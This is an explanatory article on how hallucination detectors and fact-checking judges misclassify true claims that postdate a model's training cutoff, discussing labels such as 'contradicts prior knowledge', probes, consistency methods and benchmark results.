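# Hallucination detectors that report "contradicts prior knowledge" or "possibly after the training cutoff" instead of "false"

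## How a detector comes to reject a true claim

A hallucination detector judges whether a statement, usually one that a language model wrote, is false or made up. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluently whether or not they have the facts. Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, describes hallucinating as "stating false information as if it were true". Many detectors are themselves language models. A language model learns facts only up to some date, so a true statement about something later can look to the detector much like an invention.

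On 3 January 2026 the United States attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later *Wired* magazine asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen", according to the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Perplexity, a chatbot whose makers advertise live web sources, replied that no credible reporting supported the premise of the question, and that sensational claims "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes that news organisations had already reported the capture, and that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake.

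Here, a person gave a claim to two general chatbots and each returned a verdict. General chatbots are not sold as hallucination detectors, but these two were doing a detector's job, and they did it badly.

*Wired* and CJR disagree about why the chatbots failed. *Wired* called the answers expected behaviour, because the training data of the ChatGPT version it used ended in September 2024. CJR blames the automatic routing that decides when a chatbot searches. Its colleagues at the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. The company is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The two explanations are compatible, since the training data was more than a year old and no successful search made up for it. But neither explains the wording of the answers. A model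 with old training data and no search results could have answered that it had no information on events after September 2024. Perplexity's reply did date its information, describing Maduro as president "as of late 2025", but then suggested that the reader had fallen for misinformation.

### What detectors check a claim against

Some detectors ask a model for a closed-book verdict, meaning a judgement from memory alone. In the simplest version, the model answers a single question. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida, 2025) gave models a sentence, asked "Does the input contain misinformation?" and required a yes or a no. One of the sentences described the Scottish musician Paul Mounsey as Irish. In a longer version of the prompt, the model first splits the sentence into parts and writes out what it recalls about each, then answers. The models tested are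 several generations old, but the design is still a clear example of a closed-book verdict.

A detector can also read the model's memory from its internal activity instead of asking the model a question. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called INTRA. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. For each of the middle layers, INTRA takes a weighted average of these lists and feeds it to a small classifier, which returns a probability that the statement is true. It then combines the results into one score. "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris" might score 0.98. INTRA does not consult documents or check where the claim came from.

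Other detectors put the same question to a model many times and compare the answers, on the theory that the answers will agree when the model has learned the fact and vary when it is making something up. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) separates these consistency methods from those that ask a model to rate itself and those that read its internal state, but notes that some well-known detectors combine these approaches. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) points out that if a model is overconfident about a fact, its answers will agree and the detector will miss the hallucination. The same weakness can lead a detector to reject a true claim. If a model's training data ends in 2024, it may name Maduro as the sitting president ten times out of ten, and a true report that he is in American custody would then conflict with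 all ten answers.

The remaining approach is to compare the claim with documents, which the user supplies or a search tool fetches. Su, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, call this fact verification. They note that research under the name "hallucination detection" has mostly relied on signals from the model that wrote the text, although it may use documents too. Documents can be newer than the model, which makes them especially useful for checking news, but they can also be the wrong ones. In one of Su and colleagues' cases, a model correctly answered that Taylor Momsen played Cindy Lou Who in the 2000 film of *How the Grinch Stole Christmas*. The search tool found no passage about Momsen, and the verifier labelled the answer "hallucination". When given the right passage, it labelled the same answer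 "factual".

So a detector can make a wrongful rejection, which means calling a true claim false or a real source fabricated, even without relying on memory. This can happen when it finds no evidence for the claim but must still give a verdict.

### Prior knowledge and the training cutoff

A model's prior knowledge is what it learned in training and can state without looking anything up. Papers often call it parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes this knowledge as solid on topics that many texts cover and thin on anything rare, recent or niche. A model may have no more information about a village council election from 2011 than about yesterday's news.

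The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contain little or nothing. Developers publish this date but do not all define it in quite the same way. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a cutoff for the training data and a separate "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Both fall in June 2026. The model came out on 1 September, so its knowledge was already at least two months out of date. Anthropic does not plan to retire it before September 2027, when its newest training data will be over a year old.

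Newer releases still have a gap between their training cutoff and the present. In Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 与 Claude Mythos 5.1*, a later page in Chinese, the comparison table gives a cutoff of June 2026 for every model it lists, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026. Without a search tool, GPT-6 Astra in early December 2026 is judging claims using information more than seven months old.

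A post-cutoff claim is a claim about something that happened or was published after the cutoff of the model judging it, so the same claim can be post-cutoff for one model and not for another. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) applies the label by comparing the date of an event with each model's cutoff, and notes that a model's prior knowledge relevant to a post-cutoff claim will be either outdated or missing. The Maduro question involved both, because a model with a 2024 cutoff had no information about the raid but a great deal about Maduro in office.

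### Four cases and two answers

A claim may be true or false, and the matter it concerns may be familiar or unfamiliar to the model. That gives four cases.

- **True and familiar:** the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The model recognises the claim and accepts it.
- **False and familiar:** the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The model has a fact that rules the claim out.
- **True and unfamiliar:** a real town that the training data never mentioned is in a certain district. The model has nothing for the claim and nothing against it.
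- **False and unfamiliar:** "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." The model again has nothing either way, and this time there is nothing to have, because researchers invented both names.

The Staakess sentence comes from *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025), which also formalizes the four cases by how much support a model's prior knowledge gives a claim and its negation. If the support for the claim reaches a threshold, the claim counts as true for the model. If the support for the negation reaches a threshold, the claim counts as false. If neither does, the claim is neither true nor false for that model, and both unfamiliar cases belong in this group. A detector with only two outputs has to combine "false" and "neither", even though they are different states.

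Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trace how the squeezing happens in probes, the small classifiers that read truth from a model's internal activity. Many probes assume that support for a claim and support for its negation add up to one:

P(claim) = 1 − P(not claim)

Suppose a model's real support is 0.1 for a claim and 0.1 for its negation, because it was trained on little text about the subject. If the threshold for accepting either one is 0.8, the correct result is "neither". But a detector that assumes the two scores sum to 1 infers 0.9 support for the negation and reports with high confidence that the claim is false. A score near 0.5 is also ambiguous. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that it may mean the model is unsure, or only that the probe cannot read the information the model has.

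The yes-or-no prompt has the same defect, though it involves no arithmetic. A model asked "Does the input contain misinformation?" cannot use "yes" or "no" to report that it has never seen the claim. It may answer "yes" because it recalls a fact that refutes the claim, or just because it recalls nothing about it, and the reader sees the same answer in both cases.

Some recent prompts partly separate the two. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the judging model separate instructions for factual contradiction and for unverifiable or invented detail. The contradiction prompt rightly requires reliable evidence that a claim is false, so a claim that is merely unsupported or hard to verify does not count. But the judge must still answer each prompt with one of two letters. If the second prompt is applied to a real study from last week, a judge working only from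 memory must still decide whether the study was invented or is just newer than the judge's training data.

### Counting the errors

In an invented example, a detector checks 100 claims, of which 60 are true and 40 are false. The model is familiar with 48 of the true claims and 30 of the false ones. If we generously assume that the detector never errs on a familiar claim, its accuracy depends on how it handles the 22 unfamiliar claims, of which 12 are true and 10 are false.

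| Policy | True claims flagged as false (of 60) | False claims flagged as false (of 40) | False claims passed as true | Claims with a verdict (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call unfamiliar claims false | 12 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Call unfamiliar claims true | 0 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Give no verdict on unfamiliar claims | 0 | 30 | 0 | 78 |
| Give no verdict on any claim | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The false-positive rate is the share of true claims that a detector flags as false. The detector that calls every unfamiliar claim false flags 12 out of 60 true claims, or 20%. The detection rate is the share of false claims that it flags, here 40 out of 40. Coverage is the share of all claims on which it gives a verdict instead of abstaining, here 100%.

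Abstaining on everything brings wrongful rejections to zero, and it catches nothing. A low false-positive rate is therefore no achievement on its own.

The detectors in the two middle rows both have a false-positive rate of zero and a detection rate of 75%, but one labels 10 false claims as true, while the other gives no verdict on them. This difference shows up in coverage (100% against 78%) and in the number of false claims passed as true. How much it matters depends on what happens to claims without a verdict. Abstaining does some good if a person or a search tool checks those claims, but if the software publishes everything the detector did not flag, the 10 false claims are published either way.

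The rates above divide by all the true claims or all the false ones, including claims that received no verdict. Counting only the claims that received a verdict would give the abstaining detector a detection rate of 100% (30 out of 30) and leave the rate undefined for the detector that never answers.

The false-positive rate depends on the mix of claims as well as on the detector. Suppose all 60 true claims come from this morning's news and the model has no search tool. The same detector, which calls unfamiliar claims false, would reject all 60, and its false-positive rate would rise from 20% to 100%. A test built from encyclopedia facts would not reveal this.

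The proposed remedy is to let the detector report that a claim contradicts its prior knowledge or may postdate its training, or to let it abstain. It is hard to tell whether this would stop the detector from rejecting the 12 true claims without also making it accept the 10 false ones, because the two groups look much the same from memory alone. Models can also be too lenient. The fact-checking benchmark *CANDY* (2025) documents models accepting plausible-sounding misinformation as fact. Fake images also accompanied the news of Maduro's capture, as Eurovision News Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* records. A detector that accepted every unfamiliar claim that week would have accepted both the capture and the fake photographs.

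## What each label says about the claim and about the model

Suppose a detector has to judge the claim, in early December 2026, that a certain country has a new president. Its model has a June 2026 cutoff and no search tool. The detector could return any of five outputs, and only "false" is about the country.

- "False" is correct if the country does not have a new president. What the model learned has no bearing on it.
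- "Contradicts prior knowledge", the conflict label, is correct if the model learned something incompatible with the claim, for instance that someone else holds the office.
- "Possibly after the training cutoff", the cutoff label, is correct if the change could have happened, or could first have been reported, after June 2026.
- "Not enough evidence" is correct if the documents at hand neither support the claim nor refute it.
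- "Uncertain" is correct if the detector's confidence falls short of the level it requires for a verdict.

Each output can be wrong in a different way. "Not enough evidence" can become wrong within hours if someone adds a newspaper to the documents. The conflict label is wrong for the sentence about the invented city of Staakess because it would report a gap in the model's memory as a contradiction. The cutoff label is hard to get wrong because "possibly" covers almost any claim without a date. A detector could attach it to every such claim and rarely be mistaken, but the label wouldn't be useful.

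In Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's scheme, the conflict label and "uncertain" cannot apply to the same claim, because the conflict label fits claims that count as false for the model and "uncertain" fits those that count as neither true nor false. The cutoff label depends on dates, so it can appear with either.

### A label that fits true and false claims alike

*Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025), a survey of contradictory text, gives the example of a document stating that Matt Garman has run Amazon Web Services since June 2024, when the model's memory has Andy Jassy in the job. The label "contradicts prior knowledge" is correct here, even though the claim is true. The label would also be correct if the document used an invented name instead of Garman's, which would make the claim false.

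So the conflict label can never be a wrongful rejection, because it does not call anything false. This is a gain by definition, and a detector could collect it just by renaming its "false" output. Whether the reader is better off depends on how much the label shifts the odds that the claim is false:

odds after the label = odds before the label × P(label | claim false) / P(label | claim true)

In an example with invented figures, one claim in five is false, so the odds that a claim is false are 1 to 4 before it is labelled. On medieval history, the model contradicts 80% of false claims and 2% of true ones. A false claim is therefore 40 times as likely as a true one to get the label "contradicts prior knowledge". The label raises the odds to 10 to 1, which means a labelled claim is about 91% likely to be false. On recent changes of office, the model still contradicts 80% of false claims, but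 it also contradicts 60% of true ones because its memory holds the previous officeholders. The ratio is then only 4/3, and the label raises the probability that a claim is false from 20% to 25%.

The label was correct every time in both settings. It nearly settles whether the claim is true in the first setting but is almost useless in the second, and the reader can't tell from "contradicts prior knowledge" which setting applies. A detector can partly fix this by printing the remembered fact and its date, for example "as of June 2026, the president was someone else", so that the reader has something to check.

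### Seven hard cases

The claims below are invented, except for the old story about the Great Wall. The detector is the one described above, with a June 2026 cutoff, no search tool and a date in early December. The table omits "not enough evidence" because a detector without documents could return it for every claim.

| Claim | In fact | Labels that apply | What a reader can do |
|---|---|---|---|
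| The country has a new president (in office since October) | True | Conflict and cutoff | Read any news report from the last few weeks |
| A famous actor died yesterday | True, or a hoax | Cutoff; conflict if the detector treats "alive" as still current | Look for an obituary, or wait a day |
| The recommended value of a physical constant is a figure that a committee adopted in September | True | Conflict; cutoff too, though the claim has no date in it | Open the current official table |
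| Parliament passed the Rainwater Act last week (there is no such act) | False | Cutoff; no conflict | Search the official register of laws |
| Scientists confirmed last week that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon | False | Conflict and cutoff | Check the old claim separately from the announcement |
| A mathematician proved a century-old conjecture last month | True | Cutoff; conflict with "the problem is open", not with the conjecture | Find the proof and see who or what has checked it |
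| A factory fire in 1950 killed 31 people, not 13 (historians corrected the figure in August) | True | Conflict; cutoff for the correction, not for the fire | Ask where the new figure comes from |

The claim about the new president is true and the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon is false, but both get the same two labels. Telling them apart takes general knowledge that neither label includes, namely that presidents change and the view from the Moon does not. A detector could also estimate how likely the fact is to change, but that would be a separate output with its own errors.

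Whether the actor example involves a conflict is debatable, because someone who was alive in June can have died in December. The two statements contradict each other only if the detector treats the old one as current, so the contradiction depends on the reference time, the date as of which the claim is judged.

The cutoff label is hard to apply correctly to the constant and the fire. A detector that looks for dates in the text finds none in the example of the constant. In the example of the fire it finds 1950, which is decades before the cutoff, although the correction came after it. The detector would omit the cutoff label in both cases, and the reader would see a plain contradiction of what appears to be the model's prior knowledge.

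The Rainwater Act is imaginary, but the label "possibly after the training cutoff" is still correct for it. The label gives no evidence against the act's existence, and a reader who takes it to mean "probably just new" will be misled.

### Absent from the evidence, or contradicted by it

Fact-checking datasets have had a third verdict for years. For *FEVER* (2018), Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues had people write 185,445 claims by extracting and altering facts from Wikipedia, and then had others label each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info". Annotators used the last label when nothing in Wikipedia could settle the claim, because it was either too vague or too specific. They had to set aside their own knowledge of the world. The category therefore includes true claims, false claims and claims too vague to be either, all of which annotators judged that Wikipedia, as it stood in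 June 2017, could not settle.

One of the guideline examples is the claim "Shakira is Canadian". Wikipedia described her as a Colombian singer, but Thorne and colleagues advised labeling the claim "not enough info" because a person can hold two citizenships and the page did not rule out a Canadian one.

Five years later, *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) allowed the opposite answer for the same sentence. It argues that an annotator may choose "refuted" because so much has been written about Shakira that a link to Canada would have turned up. Its dataset has 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. A claim about Kenya's first nationwide curfew since independence was labelled "not enough evidence", because an earlier curfew might have left no trace online. A claim that the Indian government had announced an internet shutdown got the same label.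 The annotator found no announcement, but the official channels did not publish in English.

The same arithmetic applies as for the conflict label. Silence counts against a claim to the extent that

P(no record | claim false) / P(no record | claim true)

exceeds 1. For Shakira the ratio is large. For a law dated last week and a model whose training data ends in June, it is exactly 1, because the model would have no record of the law either way. This gives the cutoff label its proper use. It does not make the claim any likelier to be true, but it warns the reader to give no weight to the model's never having heard of it.

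Schlichtkrull and colleagues also observe that many fact-checkers mark a claim as refuted when they simply find no support for it. These fact-checkers combine false and unsupported claims under one label, as the two-output detector does. Annotators were told to relabel such cases as "not enough evidence", unless the claim was very unlikely. The dataset's fourth label also combines different cases. It covers conflicting evidence and cherry-picking, and the guidelines allow it for claims that fail to mention a recent change in the situation. Annotators could use only documents published before the claim, as far as search dates allowed, so a true claim made before any confirmation was published could be labelled "not enough evidence".

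How much depends on this one distinction? Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured it. Researchers often test hallucination detectors on trivia questions with short reference answers, and let a language model decide which answers count as hallucinated. That model can apply either of two rules. Under "reference faithfulness", an answer is a hallucination if any claim in it lacks support in the reference. Under "factual correctness", it is a hallucination only if some claim contradicts the reference or gets a specific, checkable detail wrong. In symbols, with R for the reference and c for a claim in the answer:

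- faithfulness: some c such that R does not entail c
- factual correctness: some c such that R entails not-c, or c is specific and untrue

If the question is what colour a clear sky is and the reference answer is "Blue", "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" is a hallucination under the first rule but not under the second. "I am not sure" is also not a hallucination under the second rule.

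Valjakka and colleagues collected 900 answers from three small models. A human annotator labelled them for factual correctness, judging 401 to be hallucinated and 499 not. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, then judged the same answers under each rule. The results below are from short prompts that differed in the rule.

| Rule in the prompt | Sound answers flagged (of 499) | Hallucinated answers flagged (of 401) |
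|---|---|---|
| Flag whatever the reference does not support | 266 (53.3%) | 388 (96.8%) |
| Flag only contradictions and false details | 60 (12.0%) | 334 (83.3%) |

Changing the rule altered the label on 29.6% of the answers, and on 34.2% when the prompts were longer and more structured. Changing only the layout altered 4.3% or 9.9%. So the drop in false positives comes mostly from separating "absent" from "contradicted". The judge now misses 67 hallucinated answers, up from 13, but the total number of errors still falls by more than half.

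A model may not follow a rule even when the prompt states it. Given the same faithfulness prompt, which forbids outside knowledge, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the 499 sound answers and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 84. Under the factual-correctness prompt, the counts were much closer, at 76 and 54. To interpret a "hallucinated" label from one of these judges, a reader needs to know which model produced it as well as which definition the model was given.

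These numbers are of limited use for predicting how the judge would handle new claims, for two reasons. The human labels follow the factual-correctness rule, so a judge that followed the faithfulness prompt exactly was still counted as making errors. More important, the factual-correctness rule leaves the judge to decide whether an added detail is untrue when the reference doesn't mention it. GPT-5-mini could do that from memory for trivia from datasets published in 2017, 2018 and 2022. For a detail from last week, it would again be giving a closed-book verdict, so the 12.0% figure is little guide to its performance on news.

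Recent detector tests still group contradicted and unsupported claims together in some categories. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* uses "context inconsistency" for claims that either conflict with a supplied document or lack support in it. Two judges had almost the same balanced accuracy in this category, about 82.7%, but made different errors. Perplexity's model flagged 3.2% of the sound responses and missed 31.5% of the hallucinated ones, while OpenAI's gpt-6-sol flagged 28.8% and missed 5.9%. Their errors would differ in this direction if Perplexity's model flagged only contradictions and gpt-6-sol flagged everything unsupported, though other causes could produce the same pattern.

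### Outdated or false

Two common reasons for a contradiction are that the model's information is old and that the claim is wrong. The conflict label covers both. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) separates them for disagreements among web pages fetched by a search tool. It sorts search queries into five types, according to whether the pages agree, give different answers that can all be right, express opposing opinions or research findings, include outdated information, or include misinformation. Each type has its own appropriate response. For example, a chatbot should go by the newest page when some are outdated, and disregard the wrong page when there is misinformation.

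Pages that give the number of countries recognising same-sex marriage as 35, 37 and 38 are an example of outdated information. The example of misinformation is the release date of the fifth season of *Prison Break*. One page lists the season as running from 4 April 2017 to 30 May, while another gives 30 May as the release date. Misinformation in this scheme does not require intent to deceive, and the second page seems to confuse the end date with the release date.

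The scheme could be extended by counting a model's memory as one more page. The new president example would then be a case of outdated information, and the Great Wall example a case of misinformation. Liu and Roth, however, treat conflicts on the web and conflicts between a model's memory and its documents as different areas. This separation is practical because Cattan and colleagues' annotators had about nine pages per query to compare, often with publication dates, while a closed-book detector has only the claim and a memory that usually comes without a date.

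Sorting conflicts by type is hard to automate, even when the model has the pages. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, October 2026) tested 11 decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of writing text. On 406 of the queries, they chose the right type between 50.0% and 67.0% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, an ordinary language model, scored 70.0%. Always answering "no conflict" would have scored 35%.

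Results were worst for the misinformation type, but the original dataset contains only 5 such queries among 458, and the test had 4, which is too few to prove much. Khatri and colleagues therefore made more by taking 96 queries on which the pages agreed and rewriting one page in each so that it gave a plausible wrong answer. Gemini labelled 52.1% of the altered sets as misinformation, and 3.1% of the unaltered ones. The decision models detected between 7.3% and 66.7% of the altered sets, and the one with the most detections also raised false alarms on 17.7% of the unaltered ones. Their probabilities were more informative than their top answers. For 10 of the 11 models, the probability of misinformation was higher for an altered set than for an unaltered one at least 75% of the time. A lower threshold would catch more of the altered sets.

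Removing all publication dates, or adding a ranking of the pages by age, did not significantly change accuracy in any of 22 tests. The models seem to recognise old pages from words such as "former" and "as of" and from the values themselves. Relying on these cues could mislead a detector that must tell an update from a fabrication, because anyone can word a false claim as an update. The planted errors did not test this, since they swapped a name or a value on one page without presenting it as news.

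The chatbot that writes the answer does better when it is given the correct type. When Khatri and colleagues supplied the human-assigned type, the share of appropriate responses rose from 87.9% to 95.3%. With types predicted by Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reached 91.6%, but when a second model judged the responses, they showed no gain from the predicted types.

### Correct, or just silent

A detector can also merge labels among the answers it approves. *CHORD* (2026), by Deng, Fang and colleagues, trains a detector on the internal activity of several language models so that it works on other models too. To produce the training labels, GPT-4o compares each model's answer with a list of acceptable ones and marks it as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, such as "I don't know". Deng and colleagues include the third label so that GPT-4o does not mark an admission of uncertainty as a confident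 error.

They then merge correct answers and abstentions into one positive class and train the detector on it. This is reasonable for their purpose, because an answer that makes no claim contains no false claim. The negative class also combines two cases, since GPT-4o is told to mark an answer as a hallucination if it contradicts the acceptable answers or adds invented content that they do not support. Their formal statement of the task is narrower, and under it the detector should accept any answer that does not contradict the truth. A true detail missing from the list of acceptable answers would pass under the formal statement, but GPT-4o could mark it as invented.

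Only the model that answers the question can abstain here. The detector always returns a probability of truthfulness, so an answer scored 0.9 may be right or may be "I don't know". A person reading the answer can see which it is, but a program that keeps only the scores would count both as confirmed.

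## When a claim contradicts what the model learned

To use the conflict label, a detector has to work out what its model would have answered without being given the claim. It can ask the model once, ask it many times, measure how the claim changes the model's predictions, or read the model's internal activity. All four methods can find a contradiction, but not show whether the claim or the model is wrong.

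### Asking for a closed-book answer

The most direct method starts by rewriting the claim as a question. In an invented example, "Ana Ruiz is the country's president" becomes "Who is the country's president?" The detector gives the model the question without the claim, then compares the answer with the claim. If the two cannot both be true, the detector labels the claim "contradicts prior knowledge". If the answer is "I don't know", there is no contradiction to report.

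A model's single answer may be a guess. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, count something as a model's belief only if the model gives the same answer to several wordings of the question and rejects the alternatives. They don't rely on a single yes-or-no question because models tend to agree with whatever the user asserts. Because this test is strict, they treat the beliefs that pass it as a lower bound on what the model believes.

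It also matters that the detector asks its question before showing the model the claim. Sun and colleagues gave models a passage and told them to ignore it and answer from memory, counting an answer as correct if it matched the model's established belief. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that belief, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. If a detector shows its model a claim and then asks what the model remembers, the model may therefore repeat the claim, and the detector would fail to label a plausible falsehood as contradicting prior knowledge.

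There is a shortcut that skips the question. The detector shows the model one statement, asks whether it is correct, and computes

belief = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

from the probabilities of the two replies. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, tried this on 800 facts and got an AUROC of 0.875. AUROC is a ranking score, here the chance that a random true fact scores above a random false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The ranking was good, but 14% of the correct facts still received a low score. Pham and Tran found that a low score mixes "unfamiliar" with "false". When they attached these scores to the facts that a model was reading, its accuracy fell by 1.4 to 4.4 points because it began to ignore correct facts. So low belief in a claim is not enough for a conflict label.

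### Counting repeated answers

The detector can also repeat the question, as consistency methods do, and group the answers by meaning. If 14 out of 15 name the same man as president, the model has a settled answer for the Ruiz claim to contradict. If the 15 answers name nine different people, it does not, and the detector should not use the conflict label. Semantic entropy puts the spread into one number:

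H = −Σ p(g) log p(g)

where p(g) is the share of answers in group g. It is 0 when all the answers agree and grows as they scatter.

Pham and Tran query the model six times and count how often each recalled fact recurs. In one case, all six runs correctly gave Nikolaas Tinbergen as Richard Dawkins's doctoral adviser, while a false statement about Tinbergen's own adviser appeared in only one. But in another case, all six runs gave John Maynard Smith as Dawkins's adviser, and no signal from inside the model revealed the error.

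Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors of this kind, which they call self-consistent. They took wrong answers to trivia and science questions, asked each question 15 more times, and counted an error as self-consistent if all the answers had the same meaning. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 at telling correct answers from errors that varied, but 0.46 at telling correct answers from self-consistent errors. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied but about as many self-consistent ones.

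This is a serious defect in a hallucination detector but a smaller one in a conflict label. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, a true claim does contradict its prior knowledge, so the label is correct, but it is not evidence against the claim. The same is true when the model learned a fact that is now outdated, such as the name of a former president.

To catch errors that a model repeats, Tan and colleagues use a second model. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. On the SciQ errors that Llama-3.1-8B repeated, a classifier on that model alone had an AUROC of 0.79, and adding a classifier that uses a second model's activity raised it to 0.87. A second model would probably help less with outdated facts, because two models with similar cutoffs would have learned the same outdated answer, such as the name of a former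 president.

### Measuring how far the claim shifts the predictions

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word. A detector can collect these probabilities for the words after "The president is" twice, with and without the claim in the prompt, and measure how far apart they are. A common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities and m is their average, then

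JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

With natural logarithms, the result is 0 for identical predictions and about 0.693 for predictions with nothing in common.

Suppose the model gives the former president 90% and Ruiz 10% without the claim, and 20% and 80% with it. The divergence is 0.275. Now suppose the model has learned nothing about the country and gives ten names 10% each, including Ruiz. With the claim, it gives Ruiz 80% and divides the remaining 20% equally among the other nine. The divergence is also 0.275, although here the claim only adds information the model lacked and contradicts nothing it had learned.

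The measure can also miss a contradiction. If the model gives the former president's name such a high probability that the claim barely changes its predictions, the divergence is close to 0. So a detector that uses this method should also check whether, without the claim, the model puts most of its probability on one answer that the claim could contradict, for example 90% on one name rather than 10% on each of ten names.

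### Training a probe

To detect conflicts, a developer collects statements that agree with the model's prior knowledge and statements that contradict it, runs them through the model, and trains a probe, or small classifier, to tell the two groups apart. The detector then runs a new claim through the same model and applies the probe.

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) applies a probe to one statement at a time, which is close to what a hallucination detector does with a claim. Statements that agreed with the model's prior knowledge and statements that conflicted with it produced two separable clusters of activity. A probe trained on datasets for editing models' knowledge also worked on retrieved text. The system marks the conflicting statements so that the model gives them more weight in its answer, whereas a hallucination detector would use the same mark to flag a claim as suspect.

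Probes can run while a model is still generating text. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) describes one that labels each token (a word or piece of a word) as one of three kinds of conflict or as "no conflict". Conflicts are rare in long reasoning, so the training gives extra weight to the tokens where they occur. Without that weighting, the probe could learn to label every token "no conflict".

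It is harder to be sure what a probe has learned. Developers often train probes on prompts in which a text contradicts the model's memory. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that methods based on such prompts confuse the source of an answer with how the model resolved the conflict. A probe may also fail outside the subject it was trained on. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) tested probes on question answering and code, and found that conflict detection carried over mainly in larger models. It found no strong general signal of conflict that a linear probe could read, though signs of one began to appear as model size increased.

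A probe trained to detect hallucinations may not be reusable for the conflict label. In *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio (2026) tested this on Falcon-7B, a 2023 model with about 7 billion parameters. They trained probes to recognise when Falcon was about to hallucinate an answer to a trivia question, then ran them on questions that came with a passage either supporting or contradicting what the model had learned. The probe on the model's output scores had an AUROC of 0.655 on hallucinations and 0.517 on conflicts, where 0.5 is chance level. Probes on its inner layers also stayed near 0.5 on conflicts.

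In the reverse test, on LLaMA-3-8B, a probe trained on conflicts detected them with about 80% accuracy at layer 13 of 32, but its AUROC on three sets of hallucinated answers was again close to 0.5. Accuracy on hallucinations dipped in the middle layers, where the probes detected conflicts best.

These results show that a hallucination probe does not necessarily detect conflicts, so a developer cannot just rename its output and assume the new label is correct. They don't show that hallucination and conflict are unrelated in language models generally. Laraspata and colleagues used one small model in each direction, and *That's Deprecated!* gives some reason to expect more general conflict signals in larger models. The Falcon probe was also weak at its original task, so it had little accuracy to lose. The test changed the dataset and the prompt format along with what the probe had to detect,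 and any of these changes could have lowered the score.

Laraspata and colleagues also assume that a hallucinated answer in the prompt will conflict with the model's prior knowledge. This assumption fails for false claims on unfamiliar subjects. A model that has never encountered Staakess, the invented city, has no knowledge that a claim about it could contradict. Some of the hallucinations may therefore have involved no conflict, and a working conflict probe would correctly have detected none in those cases.

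### When a judge ignores the document

Many detectors use no probe and instead rely on a language model to make the comparison the developer specifies. If the model confuses checking a claim against the document with checking it against prior knowledge, it will attach the wrong conflict label, such as "contradicts the document" instead of "contradicts prior knowledge".

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked them to judge whether the candidate matched the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. In one case, both the reference and the candidate named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge should mark this candidate correct, because its task is only to check the match. A judge reasoning step by step marked it wrong on the grounds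 that the enemy should be Shere Khan.

The table gives results on SciQ when the swapped reference was a random answer of the same type. The last column covers only candidates that matched the swapped reference.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Matching answers accepted after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 32.1% |
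| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% |

GPT-4o did no better than chance after the swap, because it rejected most of the candidates it should have accepted. To check that memory was the cause, Lee and colleagues took questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the new reference. The drop in accuracy almost disappeared, so the judges could match candidates to a reference as long as it agreed with what they had learned.

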